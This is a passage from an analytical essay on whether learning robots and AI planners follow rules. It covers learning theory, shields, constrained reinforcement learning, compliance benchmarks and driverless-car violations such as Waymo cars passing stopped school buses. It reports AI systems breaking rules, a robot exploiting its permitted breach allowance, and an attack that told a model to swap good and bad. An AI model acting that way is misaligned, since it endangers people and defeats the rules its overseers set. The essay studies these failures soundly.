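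Assessors of software usually ask whether its data are representative, whether it makes more errors about some groups, and whether people can contest its decisions. Küçükuncular thinks that assessors of robots must also examine mechanical reliability, hazards, safe stopping and whether a person can intervene in time. The difficulty of intervening in time limits how far the remedy proposed for Tay can be applied to robots. Staff can read a message before it goes out, but they cannot approve each movement of a robot's arm, though they could approve larger steps, such as opening the drug cupboard.

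*Robots and AI are not one moral category* is an opinion article and does not show that robots always do more harm than software. A program that wrongly refuses benefits to thousands of families may do more damage than a robot that bruises a nurse. The case for requiring stronger evidence rests on how quickly a robot can cause an irreversible injury, so it applies more strongly to a robot that lifts patients than to one that folds towels.

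### When a trial costs more injuries than it prevents

A good robot helps few people while it is confined, and people elsewhere may suffer falls or overdoses that it would have prevented. RAND's researchers found a similar harm in delaying driverless cars. But they assumed the cars were safer than human drivers, whereas people run trials because they do not know whether a robot is safer.

Suppose a new robot, if every hospital adopted it, would either prevent 100 injuries a year or cause 150 extra ones, and hospitals could tell which after a year. Running a small trial for that year instead would avoid nearly all of the harm but also give up nearly all of the benefit. Immediate release is better on average only if the chance that the robot prevents injuries exceeds 60%, since 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150. If hospitals would need two more years to replace a harmful robot, it would cause 450 extra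 injuries in total, and the required chance would rise to about 82%.

Delay is therefore a strong objection when a robot already has a long record in similar hospitals, and a weak one when it is new and hard to withdraw. The calculation assumes that a small trial provides as much information in a year as a general release. It will usually provide less about rare accidents, which is a reason to enlarge the trial as soon as the early results are good.

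### Large firms, loopholes and trials that never end

Compulsory trials may also protect large companies from competition. A trial that costs €5 million adds €100 to the price of each robot for a firm that sells 50,000, and €10,000 for a firm that sells 500. Governments can reduce the difference by running shared test sites and allowing shorter trials for less dangerous machines. Ordinary liability already favours firms that can pay large claims themselves, so a special zone with pooled insurance might help small firms, though they would still have to survive without sales until the trial ended.

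A more serious worry is that companies will use trials to avoid the law. Pagallo approves of Japan's zones partly because they are highly deregulated. A city that wants investment could let a company run an ordinary business under looser rules for years and call it an experiment. If the zone also relaxed liability, people injured by the robots would bear financial losses caused by the company's research.

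The authorities can guard against this by relaxing only those rules that make the trial impossible, such as a ban on driverless machines on pavements, and by keeping the right to compensation. A public fund could pay part of the claims, which would make trials less daunting for makers but also give them less reason to be careful. The authorities should also set an end date, cap the number of robots and publish the results. Publication matters most for Pagallo's argument, because he wants to relax the rules so that insurers and lawmakers can get data, which they could not do if the company kept it secret.

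Confinement might also never end. No trial can show that a robot is free of risk. An official who releases one may get the blame for its accidents, but if she keeps it confined, hardly anyone will blame her for the falls it could have prevented. Van de Poel admits that it is hard to say when a technology stops being experimental. People have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but that is little experience for judging how to store waste for up to 10,000 years.

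To prevent endless trials, the authority can decide beforehand which results will let a robot move from one ward to ten, and from ten to general use. If it holds back a robot that has achieved them, it should have to explain why publicly. A robot that is still learning is harder to regulate, because it may change after it passes. Its maker could stop it from learning at that point or agree to continued monitoring, which adds expense but lets the robot work. If the maker refuses both, the hospital will soon be using a robot whose behaviour nobody has tested.

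## Whether a learning robot can be made to follow its rules every time

A hospital would have much less need for trials if the maker could prove before delivery that its robot will always ask the physician before taking pain medication. The maker cannot prove this by training the robot on examples alone. Engineers can sometimes prove it by adding a component that overrides what the robot has learned, but only if they can write the rule down exactly, model the ward correctly and rely on the robot's sensors.

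### What examples can prove

Under Marino and Tamburrini's standard of "probably approximately correct" learning, a robot may have an error rate of up to ε, with a chance of up to δ that it does worse. A textbook result gives a number of training examples sufficient to meet the standard.

Suppose the learning algorithm chooses from a finite set H of candidate rules, such as "ask before taking anything from the red shelf" and "ask whenever the physician is in the room". One candidate is correct, and the algorithm picks any candidate that fits all m examples. A candidate that is wrong in more than a share ε of cases has a chance below 1 − ε of fitting one random example, and below (1 − ε)^m of fitting all of them. That is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits every example is below |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

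m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With δ = 0.01, the formula gives these numbers:

| Candidate rules | Tolerated error ε | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 18,400 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | about 32,200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | about 18.4 million |
| 1 million | 0 | infinitely many |

Adding candidates requires few extra examples, but reducing the error requires many, and no finite number reduces it to zero. However many rounds the robot has seen, there may be a rarer situation it has not seen, such as two patients with the same name in neighbouring beds. The exception is a machine that can meet only a short, known list of situations, because engineers can check them all, but nobody has such a list for a hospital ward.

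The formula is also little help with the neural networks that most learning robots use. A small network with a million 16-bit numbers has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. If each counts as a candidate, the formula requires about 11 billion examples for an error rate of one in 1,000. Networks often do well with far fewer, so the formula overstates how many they need, but a maker cannot use that to guarantee that a particular network will do well.

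### Penalties and allowances

The simplest remedy for a robot that learns by reward is to subtract a penalty from its reward each time it breaks a rule. This does not guarantee that the robot will follow its rules, as the example of the slow physician showed.

Penalties can also keep a robot from reaching most of its goals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, trained a standard learning algorithm for a million steps on each of 50 rules in a simulated grid world. Without penalties for collisions and broken rules, one version reached all of its goals. With them, it reached 10.7% of its goals and finished its task without a breach in 8.0% of test episodes. It may have learned to avoid moving because moving risked a penalty.

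A constrained Markov decision process keeps the breaches separate from the reward. The algorithm looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

where r is the reward at step t, c is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps slightly less weight. Designers no longer have to guess the right penalty, because they set the limit d directly. But d only limits an average. If it works out at 0.1 skipped checks per shift, the robot may skip one check every ten shifts, and it will collect the most reward by using that whole allowance on the rounds when the physician is slowest.

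Designers can instead limit the chance of any breach during a shift:

Pr(at least one breach) ≤ p

A robot that averages at most 0.01 rule breaches per shift meets this limit for p = 1%, since every shift with a breach adds at least one to the count. The reverse is not true, because a robot that breaks rules in only 1% of shifts might break them 50 times in each of those shifts.

Engineers calculate both kinds of limit from the probability that each action leads to each outcome, and on a ward they have to estimate those probabilities. If the physician is slow twice as often as they assumed, the robot may exceed its limit even though the calculation was correct. A robot that is still learning may also exceed its limit before it finds a policy that complies.

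### Blocking the forbidden action

Preventing every breach usually requires a separate component, called a shield, between the learned policy and the motors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) shows how to build one automatically from a model of the robot's surroundings and a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never" and "not until". If the policy chooses an action that would break the rule, the shield replaces that action. The drug cupboard that opens only with the physician's signed permission works in much the same way.

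A shield also has to block some actions that are harmless in themselves, because they lead to situations in which the robot can no longer avoid breaking a rule. For example, a robot moving at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 2 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second squared, that is 2 metres. A shield that enforces a rule against hitting people therefore has to keep the robot below that speed when someone is standing less than 2 metres ahead.

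If the model and the written rule are correct, a shielded robot never breaks the rule, whatever it has learned. This holds even while the robot is still learning, because the shield does not change when the policy does. A limit on an average or a probability gives a weaker guarantee.

Shields work best with plain prohibitions. To handle duties that have exceptions, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a module that determines which obligations and permissions currently apply, using a logic in which a more specific rule overrides a general one. They tested it on software that played a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat the ghosts.

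On a ward, such a supervisor could combine the rule about asking the physician with an exception for emergencies. It could also apply duties that arise only after a breach, such as reporting at once that the robot took morphine without permission. If every available action breaks a rule, the supervisor picks the least bad one. It therefore guarantees only that the robot follows the written rules whenever it can, which is weaker than a shield's guarantee. The supervisor checks only the actions available at that moment, so it may let the robot get into a situation where every action breaks a rule.

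### What the proof takes for granted

A proof about a shield applies only to the model of the ward. Suppose a cleaner has just mopped the floor, so the robot brakes at only half the assumed rate. It now needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and the shield will let it run into someone 3 metres away. Engineers can base the model on the most slippery floor they expect, but the robot would then have to slow to about 1.4 metres per second whenever someone is 2 metres ahead, and it would still be unsafe on a more slippery floor.

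Shields also depend on perception. If a robot recognises morphine by reading labels, misreads one label in 1,000 and makes 50 decisions a day about pain medication, it will misread a label about once every 20 days. The proof that it always asks before taking a box it has identified as morphine is still valid, but it does not protect the patient when the robot misreads the label. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem, for example by keeping all the morphine in one locked cupboard so that the robot does not have to recognise it.

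*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a physical robot that learned from people's instructions who owned the objects around it and what it must not do with them. In practice, its rule against throwing away people's belongings covered only objects it judged likely enough to have an owner. If it was 75% sure that a wallet had an owner, it would refuse to throw the wallet away only if its user had set the threshold for obeying the rule below 75%. A lower threshold protects more wallets but leaves more rubbish on the table.

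Other rules are hard to express formally. Engineers can express "stay below 1 metre per second" in temporal logic fairly easily. To express "Do not interrupt a mourning family", they would have to define mourning in terms of what a camera and a microphone record. They would probably train a network to recognise it from examples, and the shield would then be no more reliable than that network.

### Rules that a perfect robot would still break

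Even a robot with perfect knowledge and no learned errors can fail to comply, because some rules are impossible to keep together. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, programmed a simulated cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. They gave it four rules and weighted each by its importance:

- Keep all rooms clean at all times (weight 1).
- Do not interrupt people who are talking (weight 5).
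- Do not get damaged (weight 200).
- Do not injure people or let them come to harm (weight 40,000).

The robot cannot keep the first rule, even without the others, because the person keeps making messes and the robot has to stop cleaning to recharge. Every policy has zero probability of satisfying the rule, so an algorithm that looks for the policy most likely to satisfy it ranks cleaning no higher than standing still.

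Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend rules temporarily, at a cost. At each step it either keeps or suspends each rule, and it chooses the policy with the lowest expected total of

Σ γ^t w_t

where w_t is the combined weight of the rules it suspends at step t, and γ is 0.99. The robot can now see that recharging breaks the rule about clean rooms for a while, whereas a flat battery would break it forever.

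In one test, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97, while the penalty for vacuuming it up is 200, so the robot waits. In another, it finds broken glass, and the person has a 12.5% chance of walking into the room at each step. The penalty for ignoring the glass for one step is at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

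In the last test, the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone. The penalty for interrupting the call and leaving the glass on the floor forever is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 104, where 0.8 is the chance that the call is still going on when the robot arrives. This is less than the penalty of 200 for vacuuming, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up.

The result depends on γ as well as the weights. If γ were 0.995, the total penalty for a permanently dirty floor would be 200 instead of 100, so the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz use γ to keep the total finite, and they acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. Someone at the hospital would have to make these choices, and they might not realise that γ was one of them.

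The method also needs the probability of every outcome of every action, as well as rules and weights that people have set in advance. Computation grows exponentially with the number of rules. Ten rules give 1,024 combinations of rules to keep or suspend at every step, and 30 give more than a billion.

Better-written rules would remove some of these conflicts. A robot might always keep a rule to clean up each mess within ten minutes, and a hospital that wants perfect compliance should start with rules that are possible to follow. But however the rules are written, a robot cannot warn someone about broken glass without interrupting the call. A robot that faces such a choice will break one of its rules, and its compliance rate will fall below 100% even though it made no mistake.

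### How often current systems comply

Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 are of AI models that could plan a robot's actions, rather than of robots. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces 550 simulated scenes in which a robot can reach its goal by either following or breaking an unspoken social rule. For example, it can cross a road at the pedestrian crossing or take the direct route. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each received a view of the scene, a goal and a list of possible actions, and had to return a plan.

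The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the rule in only 24.7%. A reminder of the general type of rule, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%. Even when the instructions stated the exact rule, compliance reached only 63.8%. Fewer of the remaining failures came from overlooking the rule, and more came from sacrificing either the rule or the goal for the other.

Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help:

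| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Rule followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Description of the relevant people and objects | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Pointing out the relevant facts, without mentioning any rule, improved compliance almost as much as stating the rule. Gemini had apparently learned most of the rules but did not recognize when they applied, so a longer rulebook would not help much with this problem.

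Some of the failures are debatable. Without help, no model complied in any of the 150 trials where the unspoken rule was to wash a used dish, but an owner who had not asked for this might not call it a violation.

In NormGym, the models could not have known the rules beforehand, because Li and colleagues made them arbitrary. One group of rules, for example, made everyone queue in a zigzag or some other odd shape. A newcomer controlled by the model spent 200 steps among simulated characters, and a red cross marked anyone who broke the rule. The model then had to complete new tasks without a single violation, both in the same layout and in unfamiliar ones:

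| Newcomer | Same layout | Unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each rule (25 rules) | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Conventional planning program, given the rule | 100% | 100% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the rule, it reached 99.7% of its goals in the familiar layout, so nearly all of its remaining failures were rule violations. It broke rules even though it was given everyone's exact position and did not have to recognise anything. The conventional program never failed, as one would expect when the model of the surroundings, the perception and the written rule are all perfect.

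The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others penalised, and hardly anything from watching others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol kept to a mistaken rule while other characters broke it 173 times without penalty. It dropped the rule only after it was penalised itself. A ward robot that learned like this would have to break each local custom before learning it, which is a good reason to let it do so somewhere harmless.

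AI models also often fail to follow physical limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on ASIMOV-2.0, a set of safety tests from Google DeepMind. In one part, the model received an image and a limit, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kg, and had to point to the objects that the robot could handle. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

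The best models did much better on written descriptions of accidents, identifying the likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower on videos than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Evidently, a model that can identify heavy boxes as dangerous in text may still fail to recognise one in a picture.

These figures do not measure how often a robot would break rules in daily use, because Jindal and colleagues kept only images in which people agreed that at least one object was forbidden, and most rooms contain fewer such objects. They also found that a little training can reduce violations a lot. After they trained one of Google's robotics models on 200 further examples, it had the lowest violation rate of any model they tested.

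Models score higher when they only have to judge an action. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models can recognise when an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. It uses scenes from homes and offices and reports of hospital injuries. The best result, 84.3% agreement with human judgements, came from giving the model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that the researchers had generated from the data. They also demonstrated that a robot can reject actions that its constitution forbids, but the 84.3% measures answers to questions, not a robot's conduct.

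Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, used dilemmas from science fiction, such as whether a spaceship's computer should let an astronaut back in. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 79.4% of answers without a constitution and on 95.8% with the best one, an amended version of Asimov's laws. This looks close to full compliance, but there are several reasons to discount it:

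- The test covers only the 189 answers on which all three human judges agreed, which are probably the easy ones.
- The researchers tried 182 constitutions, so the highest score partly reflects luck.
- Without a constitution, the model had to say whether an answer was desirable. With one, it had to say whether the answer broke the constitution, which is usually an easier question.
- When the researchers told the model to swap good and bad, agreement under the same amended laws fell to 45.0%.

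A constitution of 128 rules held up much better under that attack, at 92.3%. But it was more than 300,000 characters long, and few hospital managers would read it before approving the robot.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google DeepMind's new planning model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear, and that it follows physical constraints much better than the previous version. But according to the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

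A robot controlled by a model that breaks rules this often could still be fairly safe if it had a good shield. Suppose the model proposes a forbidden action one time in ten, and the shield misreads the situation one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the robot breaks the rule one time in 1,000. But if both rely on the same camera, glare on a label may mislead them together, and at worst the robot would break the rule one time in 100. Giving the shield a different kind of sensor, such as a reader for chips in the medicine boxes, would make joint failures less likely.

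## What driverless cars show about tolerated rule-breaking

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in American cities, although nobody has proved that they will obey every traffic rule. They are in effect locked robots, because their behaviour changes when the company updates their software, not while they drive. Police, schools and federal agencies record many of their violations, so these taxis are the best-documented case of learning robots that the public tolerates even though they sometimes break rules.

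### Three rules a car might break on purpose

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart asked whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit within some tolerance, or edge through pedestrians. They pointed out that human drivers mount the pavement or cross a white line to let an emergency vehicle through.

*Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), by the British road safety charity IAM RoadSmart, reports that 56% of respondents accepted a driverless car mounting the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass, and 52% accepted it to avoid an accident. Many argued that a car should never mount the pavement at speed. The charity itself would allow the manoeuvre only if a full safety case justified it. Most respondents rejected edging through pedestrians if it carried any risk of injury. The respondents were people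 and organisations who chose to answer a long legal document, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion.

PACTS, the road safety body, was stricter. In its reply, *Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) Response to the Law Commissions*, Norbury said that automated cars should comply with traffic laws and make pedestrians and cyclists feel safe, for example by not passing them closely or at speed except in an emergency.

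The three cases should be judged differently. A car that mounts an empty pavement to let an ambulance pass is justified in breaking the rule. A car that slightly exceeds the speed limit to keep up with traffic copies a habit that the police mostly tolerate. Edging forward through pedestrians is harder to judge. Pedestrians who know that a car will always stop for them can hold it up for as long as they like, so a car that never edges forward might be unable to leave a crowded football ground.

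The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed the review, requires only an "acceptably low" risk of traffic infractions, so regulators will still have to decide which deliberate breaches to accept. In the United States, the violations that have caused the most trouble are ones that nobody wanted.

### Driving past stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars mostly did so until 20 August 2025, when the company released software that changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. According to Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car would stop for a bus, or begin to, then drive on to get out of the way because its software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking such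 vehicles, but it had not caused this behaviour until the predictions changed.

On 22 September in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped and then drove around the front of a school bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, learned of it from the news and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

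Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, and the company repaired all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. It linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025) quotes the district's lawyer, who complained that five of the 19 came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates. Those five do not prove that the repair failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

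Later violations are harder to explain. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* (2025) reports that on 1 December a car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and the district's police chief said Waymo refused. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the district had counted 23 violations by late January 2026, and that schools in Atlanta had counted nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta violations happened before 20 August, the faulty release cannot have caused those.

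At least one violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus coming the other way. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars driven by people also passed the bus during the same stop.

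Better training of the car's software might have made the question unnecessary, but a person gave the wrong answer. A driverless taxi's compliance rate therefore measures the whole service, including the staff who help the car.

### Where the investigations stand

In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 cars, to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises the agency's filing of 6 November. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the agency treats the total as confidential.

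The public figures give a rough minimum for the number of violations after the repair. Austin had documented 14 violations before Waymo's letter of 5 November. If NHTSA's count includes all of those, at least 15 others must have happened after the repair, which is more than the school districts had publicly reported by January.

Waymo says that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations may mean that a later repair worked, but schools were closed for part of that time, and an incident leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it. A recall query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that Waymo's repair failed.

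The NTSB had not announced a probable cause either. It opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, thought it could take up to 24 months. Waymo can therefore update its software several times before investigators explain the behavior of the version they are studying.

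### Traffic violations under a human supervisor

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that cars using it had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road, and that some had crashed and injured people. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that it included 62 complaints by December, up from 58 in October. Many of the drivers in accidents said the car had given them no warning.

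The 62 complaints about 2.9 million vehicles can't be used to estimate a violation rate, because drivers who stop the car from running a red light rarely write to the government about it. According to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* (2026), Tesla searched its own records for keywords related to traffic violations and in January 2026 still had 8,313 records to check by hand. Many of them had nothing to do with violations. NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 23 February.

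The agency has since moved another investigation of the same system to a more serious stage, but that one concerns crashes in glare, fog and dust, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. It is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which operate without a supervising driver, exceed speed limits in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition came with three videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant it.

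Tesla tells regulators that the driver is responsible for intervening. A driver can prevent violations, but only if he notices in time, and a system that drives well for hours gives him little practice. Supervision also makes it harder to measure what the system has learned, because the record combines its mistakes with the driver's corrections.

### Few crashes and repeated breaches

Waymo's crash record looks much better than its record with school buses. In late 2025 it claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR notes that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November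 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

These percentages are the company's own. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's finding, based on federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. The newspaper compared Waymo's crash rate with its earlier rate, not with that of human drivers.

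Serious crashes are so rare that estimates of how much driverless cars reduce them have a wide margin of error. If human drivers would have caused 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles and Waymo's cars had two (both figures are invented), the reduction would be 90%. But the usual 95% confidence interval for the expected number, given a count of two, runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 64% to 99%. Minor crashes are more common, so they give a narrower interval, but people often don't report theirs, whereas Waymo has to report its own to the government. A fair comparison also has to cover the same types of road, since Waymo began driving on freeways only in 2025.

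Even a 64% reduction would be a large gain. The figure for pedestrians matters too, because their injuries could have risen even as the average improved. If Waymo's claim is correct, pedestrians have benefited about as much as anyone.

A collision in January 2026 shows that the assessment of a driverless car depends on which human driver it is compared with. Near a school in Santa Monica, California, a child ran into the road from behind a parked car, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. The company said that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. This is good evidence that the car braked fast, but the model places the human driver in the same situation as the car, and a careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars might already have slowed down. NHTSA (2026) is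 investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place.

Driverless cars can break traffic rules repeatedly and still have few crashes, because a violation seldom leads to a crash. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose they met 60,000 over 20 weeks and wrongly passed 60, a compliance rate of 99.9%. If one wrong pass in 1,000 seriously injured a child, those 60 would be expected to cause 0.06 such injuries. The cars would cover 40 million miles in that time. At the invented rates above, human drivers would cause eight serious crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars 0.8, a reduction of 90%. Adding the 0.06 injuries would lower the reduction to about 89%.

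Nobody would notice such a change in the crash statistics, even though the cars were breaking the same law three times a week. Waymo also pointed out in its recall notice that a car's systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while it passed a bus. Those systems offer some protection, but sensors cannot detect a child hidden behind the bus, which is partly why the law makes drivers wait.

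Waymo claims that its cars are also better than human drivers around school buses. It cites more than 10,000 violations a year by people in Austin, and School Bus Fleet reports that people committed the vast majority of the thousands recorded in the 2025–26 school year. But there are far more human drivers, so nobody can check the claim without knowing what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. If people committed 5,000 violations in the months when Waymo's cars committed 24, Waymo's rate was lower only if that share was more than about 0.5%.

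### Enforcement without a driver

When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could not ticket it because state law allowed them to cite only a human driver. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reviews the incident and investigates if necessary, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). If the manufacturer cannot correct the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

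The company must report the details of an incident to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if it is serious. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) reported in August that California had started issuing citations under the new rules, but it gave no number and described none of the citations. It also quoted Koopman's view that a documented record helps the DMV act on patterns, while a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company. At $300 each, for example, 20 of Austin's tickets come to $6,000.

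Remote assistants need attention too, as the wrong answer from Michigan showed. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* describes a bill by state senator Dave Cortese that would limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor. Cortese also wants operators to understand California's traffic laws.

The DMV's power over permits has had a larger effect than any ticket. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 because its cars kept entering closed construction zones, and it recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It resumed freeway service later that year. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways.

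The California DMV's order bars Waymo's robotaxis from freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the fault (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo may still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. It then suspended freeway service in other states too. The DMV acted because of repeated violations, although nobody had been hurt in the construction zones.

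### What the record means for the four positions

Supporters of guaranteed compliance can point out that one software release gave more than 3,000 cars the same fault. A shield that kept a car from moving while a bus had its stop arm out might have prevented many of these violations, since the car had usually recognised the bus and stopped for it. It would have helped less on 12 January, when the car was uncertain what it had detected. To prevent that violation, the shield would have had to ignore the assistant and keep the car waiting until the uncertainty was resolved. The record therefore supports adding strict limits for a few clear rules, but not banning cars that lack a full guarantee, because a ban would probably have increased the number of serious crashes if Waymo's figures are even roughly correct.

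The same figures are the best evidence for permitting robots that do less harm than people. But the school district wanted the cars off the road only for a few hours on school days. Most of the safety benefit would have remained under that restriction, so Waymo's low overall crash rate was a weak reason to refuse.

The bus fault is an awkward case for supporters of justified rule-breaking. The cars had to balance a duty to stay put against a duty not to block other vehicles, and they made the wrong choice, although a driver balancing the same duties is right to move aside for an ambulance. The designers' general idea was sound, but a small change in how the cars predicted others' behaviour turned a sensible exception into repeated illegal driving. Anyone who lets a robot make exceptions should retest those exceptions whenever any part of its software changes, even a part unrelated to rules.

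Experience with driverless cars gives mixed support for testing robots in controlled environments before release. Waymo had extensive driving experience before August 2025, validated its repair before installing it, and released it in stages, yet violations continued. Supervised trials don't prevent every death either, since a test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The DMV's power to send the cars back to supervised testing on one type of road worked better. Confinement is more useful if regulators can reimpose it after release, and can do so for a single task.

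### Why homes and hospitals are different

Waymo owns every car it had to repair, so it could update the whole fleet in 12 days and suspend freeway service everywhere at once. A family that buys a household robot may ignore an update or keep using a function the maker wants to withdraw. Tesla's customers are in a similar position, and that investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles.

Violations in homes are also much harder to detect. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film any car that passes them, and the footage shows whether the stop arm was out. Few families would accept a camera that records whether the robot left a knife within a child's reach. A hospital could log each time the drug cupboard opens, but nurses would still have to judge whether the robot had interrupted a grieving family.

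Regulators can also restrict a driverless car more easily than a household robot. They can bar a car from freeways and still allow it on other streets, whereas nobody licenses a household robot room by room. A car can usually stop when its software cannot determine what to do, though Waymo's cars blocked junctions in San Francisco when a power cut in December 2025 put the traffic lights out. A robot lifting a patient cannot stop so easily.

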